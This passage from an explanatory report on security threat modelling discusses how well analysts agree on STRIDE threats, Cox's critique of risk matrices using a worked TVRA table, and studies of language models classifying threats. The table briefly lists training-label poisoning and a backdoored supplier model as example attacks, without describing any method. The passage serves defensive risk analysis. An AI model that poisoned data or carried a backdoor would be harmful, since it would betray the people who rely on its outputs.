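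*Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019) gives more detail for one pair of teams. The STRIDE team wrote down 27 threats and the eSTRIDE team 13. The researchers judged none of them wrong, but they set aside 15 of the STRIDE team's threats because the descriptions contained too little information to judge. If they had counted these 15 as wrong, roughly as Mbaka and Tuma did with their students, the team's precision would have been 12 ÷ 27, or 0.44, almost the same as the students' 0.40 and 0.43.

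The same comparison provides a little evidence about how well analysts agree. The STRIDE team found four high-priority threats. The eSTRIDE team found the same four and four more that the STRIDE team missed.

People seem to agree much more when they check threats than when they look for them. In the publishing study, two experts independently marked 260 reported threats and disagreed about fewer than 4%. However, both had co-written the study, and they had agreed beforehand which catalogue entries applied, so they shared a list that two analysts from different companies would not have.

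None of these researchers asked several analysts to score the same attack with TVRA's five factors. It is therefore unknown how often analysts would disagree about a borderline case such as the stolen password, where one point changes the risk class. Researchers could find out fairly cheaply by giving 20 analysts the same description and comparing their totals. They could also count how many analysts merged the lapsed domain and the planted picture into one entry.

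### What multiplying ranks does to the order

Even if analysts agreed on every rating, a risk matrix could still put the risks in the wrong order. A risk matrix is a table, like TVRA's, that turns a likelihood rating and an impact rating into a risk rating. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that such tables can give the same rating to very different risks and can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. If the frequent harms tend to be small and the rare ones large, decisions based on the table can be worse than random.

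An example on TVRA's scale shows how this happens. The figures are invented because TVRA doesn't use yearly probabilities. In this example, "unlikely" means a 1% to 10% chance a year, and "likely" means 30% to 70%. A loss under $100,000 has an impact of 1, and a loss over $5 million has an impact of 3. The expected loss is the chance multiplied by the loss.

| Attack | Chance per year | Loss | Expected loss | TVRA risk |
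|---|---|---|---|---|
| A contractor poisons the labels | 9%, unlikely (1) | $10 million (3) | $900,000 | 3, major |
| A supplier's model has a backdoor | 9%, unlikely (1) | $4 million (2) | $360,000 | 2, minor |
| A dealer plants pictures | 35%, likely (3) | $200,000 (2) | $70,000 | 6, critical |
| Pranksters post false captions | 35%, likely (3) | $20,000 (1) | $7,000 | 3, major |

TVRA gives the supplier's backdoor the lowest score and the planted pictures the highest, although the backdoor's expected loss is about five times as large. Of the six pairs that the four attacks form, TVRA puts two in the right order and three in the wrong order, and scores one as a tie. Tossing a coin for each pair would get three right on average.

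Part of the problem is that TVRA reduces five likelihood labels to three values. Suppose the carmaker adds a control that cuts the contractor's chance of success from 9% to 0.1%. The label changes from "unlikely" to "very unlikely" and the expected loss falls from $900,000 to $10,000. But both labels have the value 1, so the risk stays at 3, and the cost-benefit sheet records the cost of the control but no benefit.

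Numbering the labels from 1 to 5 would help somewhat. The four risks would then score 6, 4, 8 and 4, with three pairs in the right order, two in the wrong order and one tied. The remaining errors come from the impact scale, where going from 2 to 3 multiplies the score by 1.5 but can multiply the loss by 50.

Defenders of coarse ratings reply that the ratings are meant to order work rather than measure loss. A team can decide which threat to discuss first without knowing whether the chance of poisoning is 5% or 9%. ETSI uses its risk classes this way. Precise-looking probabilities could also do harm if a manager took them for measurements.

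The reply answers the complaint that the scores are imprecise, but it is weaker against the example, where the order itself is wrong. The example deliberately combines high chances with small losses, though, and a table of this kind orders attacks much better when the likelier ones also do more damage. Cox's argument is mathematical, so it can show that such errors are possible but not how often they occur in real analyses. He recommended using the tables with caution, and a cautious analyst could separately review every threat with an impact of 3, whatever its product. In the example, this would lead to a review of the contractor's poisoned labels but not the supplier's backdoor.

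### Language models as threat-modelling assistants

A language model might help by suggesting some of the many threats that people overlook. The published tests mostly measure whether a model can assign a given threat to the right STRIDE category, rather than find threats itself.

*LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025) tested how well five models categorize threats to 5G mobile networks. The highest accuracy was 72%. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok-2 had relatively high precision but missed more of the correct categories, while Sonar and Gemini 2.5 Pro missed fewer but gave more wrong ones. The paper warns that such errors could lead an operator to omit a necessary countermeasure or pay for an unnecessary one.

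Whether 72% accuracy is good depends on the scoring. If each threat counts as six yes-or-no answers, one per category, and two categories typically apply, a program that always answered "no" would be about 67% accurate (4 ÷ 6). Precision and recall are therefore more useful than accuracy here.

Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026), in *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, ran a larger test on the same kind of task. They tested eight models in 52 configurations, varying model size, the prompt and how the model chose its words. Some models had extra training on telecommunications or security. Larger models generally did better, but the gains were inconsistent, and the researchers judged them insufficient for reliable threat modelling. Some outputs were invalid, so a company automating the task would also have to check for unusable answers.

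Models improve quickly, and the five from the 2025 test are already old, so neither study shows the limit of what an assistant can do. The reference answers are a more lasting problem. Specialists can be inconsistent about categories, as the Husky AI case study showed, so some of a model's errors may be defensible readings. A model might also get full marks for labelling both the lapsed domain and the planted picture as tampering if the reference answers used the same label, even though this would give the analyst no reason to treat them separately.

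An assistant could also help people judge threats that others have already listed. Mbaka and Tuma (2024), in *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models*, designed an experiment to test this and piloted it with 41 master's students. Each participant receives a list of threats, half real and half bogus, for two common software tasks, along with a data flow diagram, access to GPT-3.5, both or neither. The researchers expected that people who trusted the model's first answer would accept more bogus threats.

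Random assignment makes this a good way to measure whether advice improves people's judgement, but the result would still depend on which threats the researchers decided were real. One of their bogus threats is that an attacker without privileges could submit code to a GitHub repository, which they reject because the owner can set rules to protect it. A participant who accepted this threat would be marked wrong, even if they reasoned that the owner might have forgotten to set those rules, or that a stranger could propose a harmful change and persuade a maintainer to accept it.
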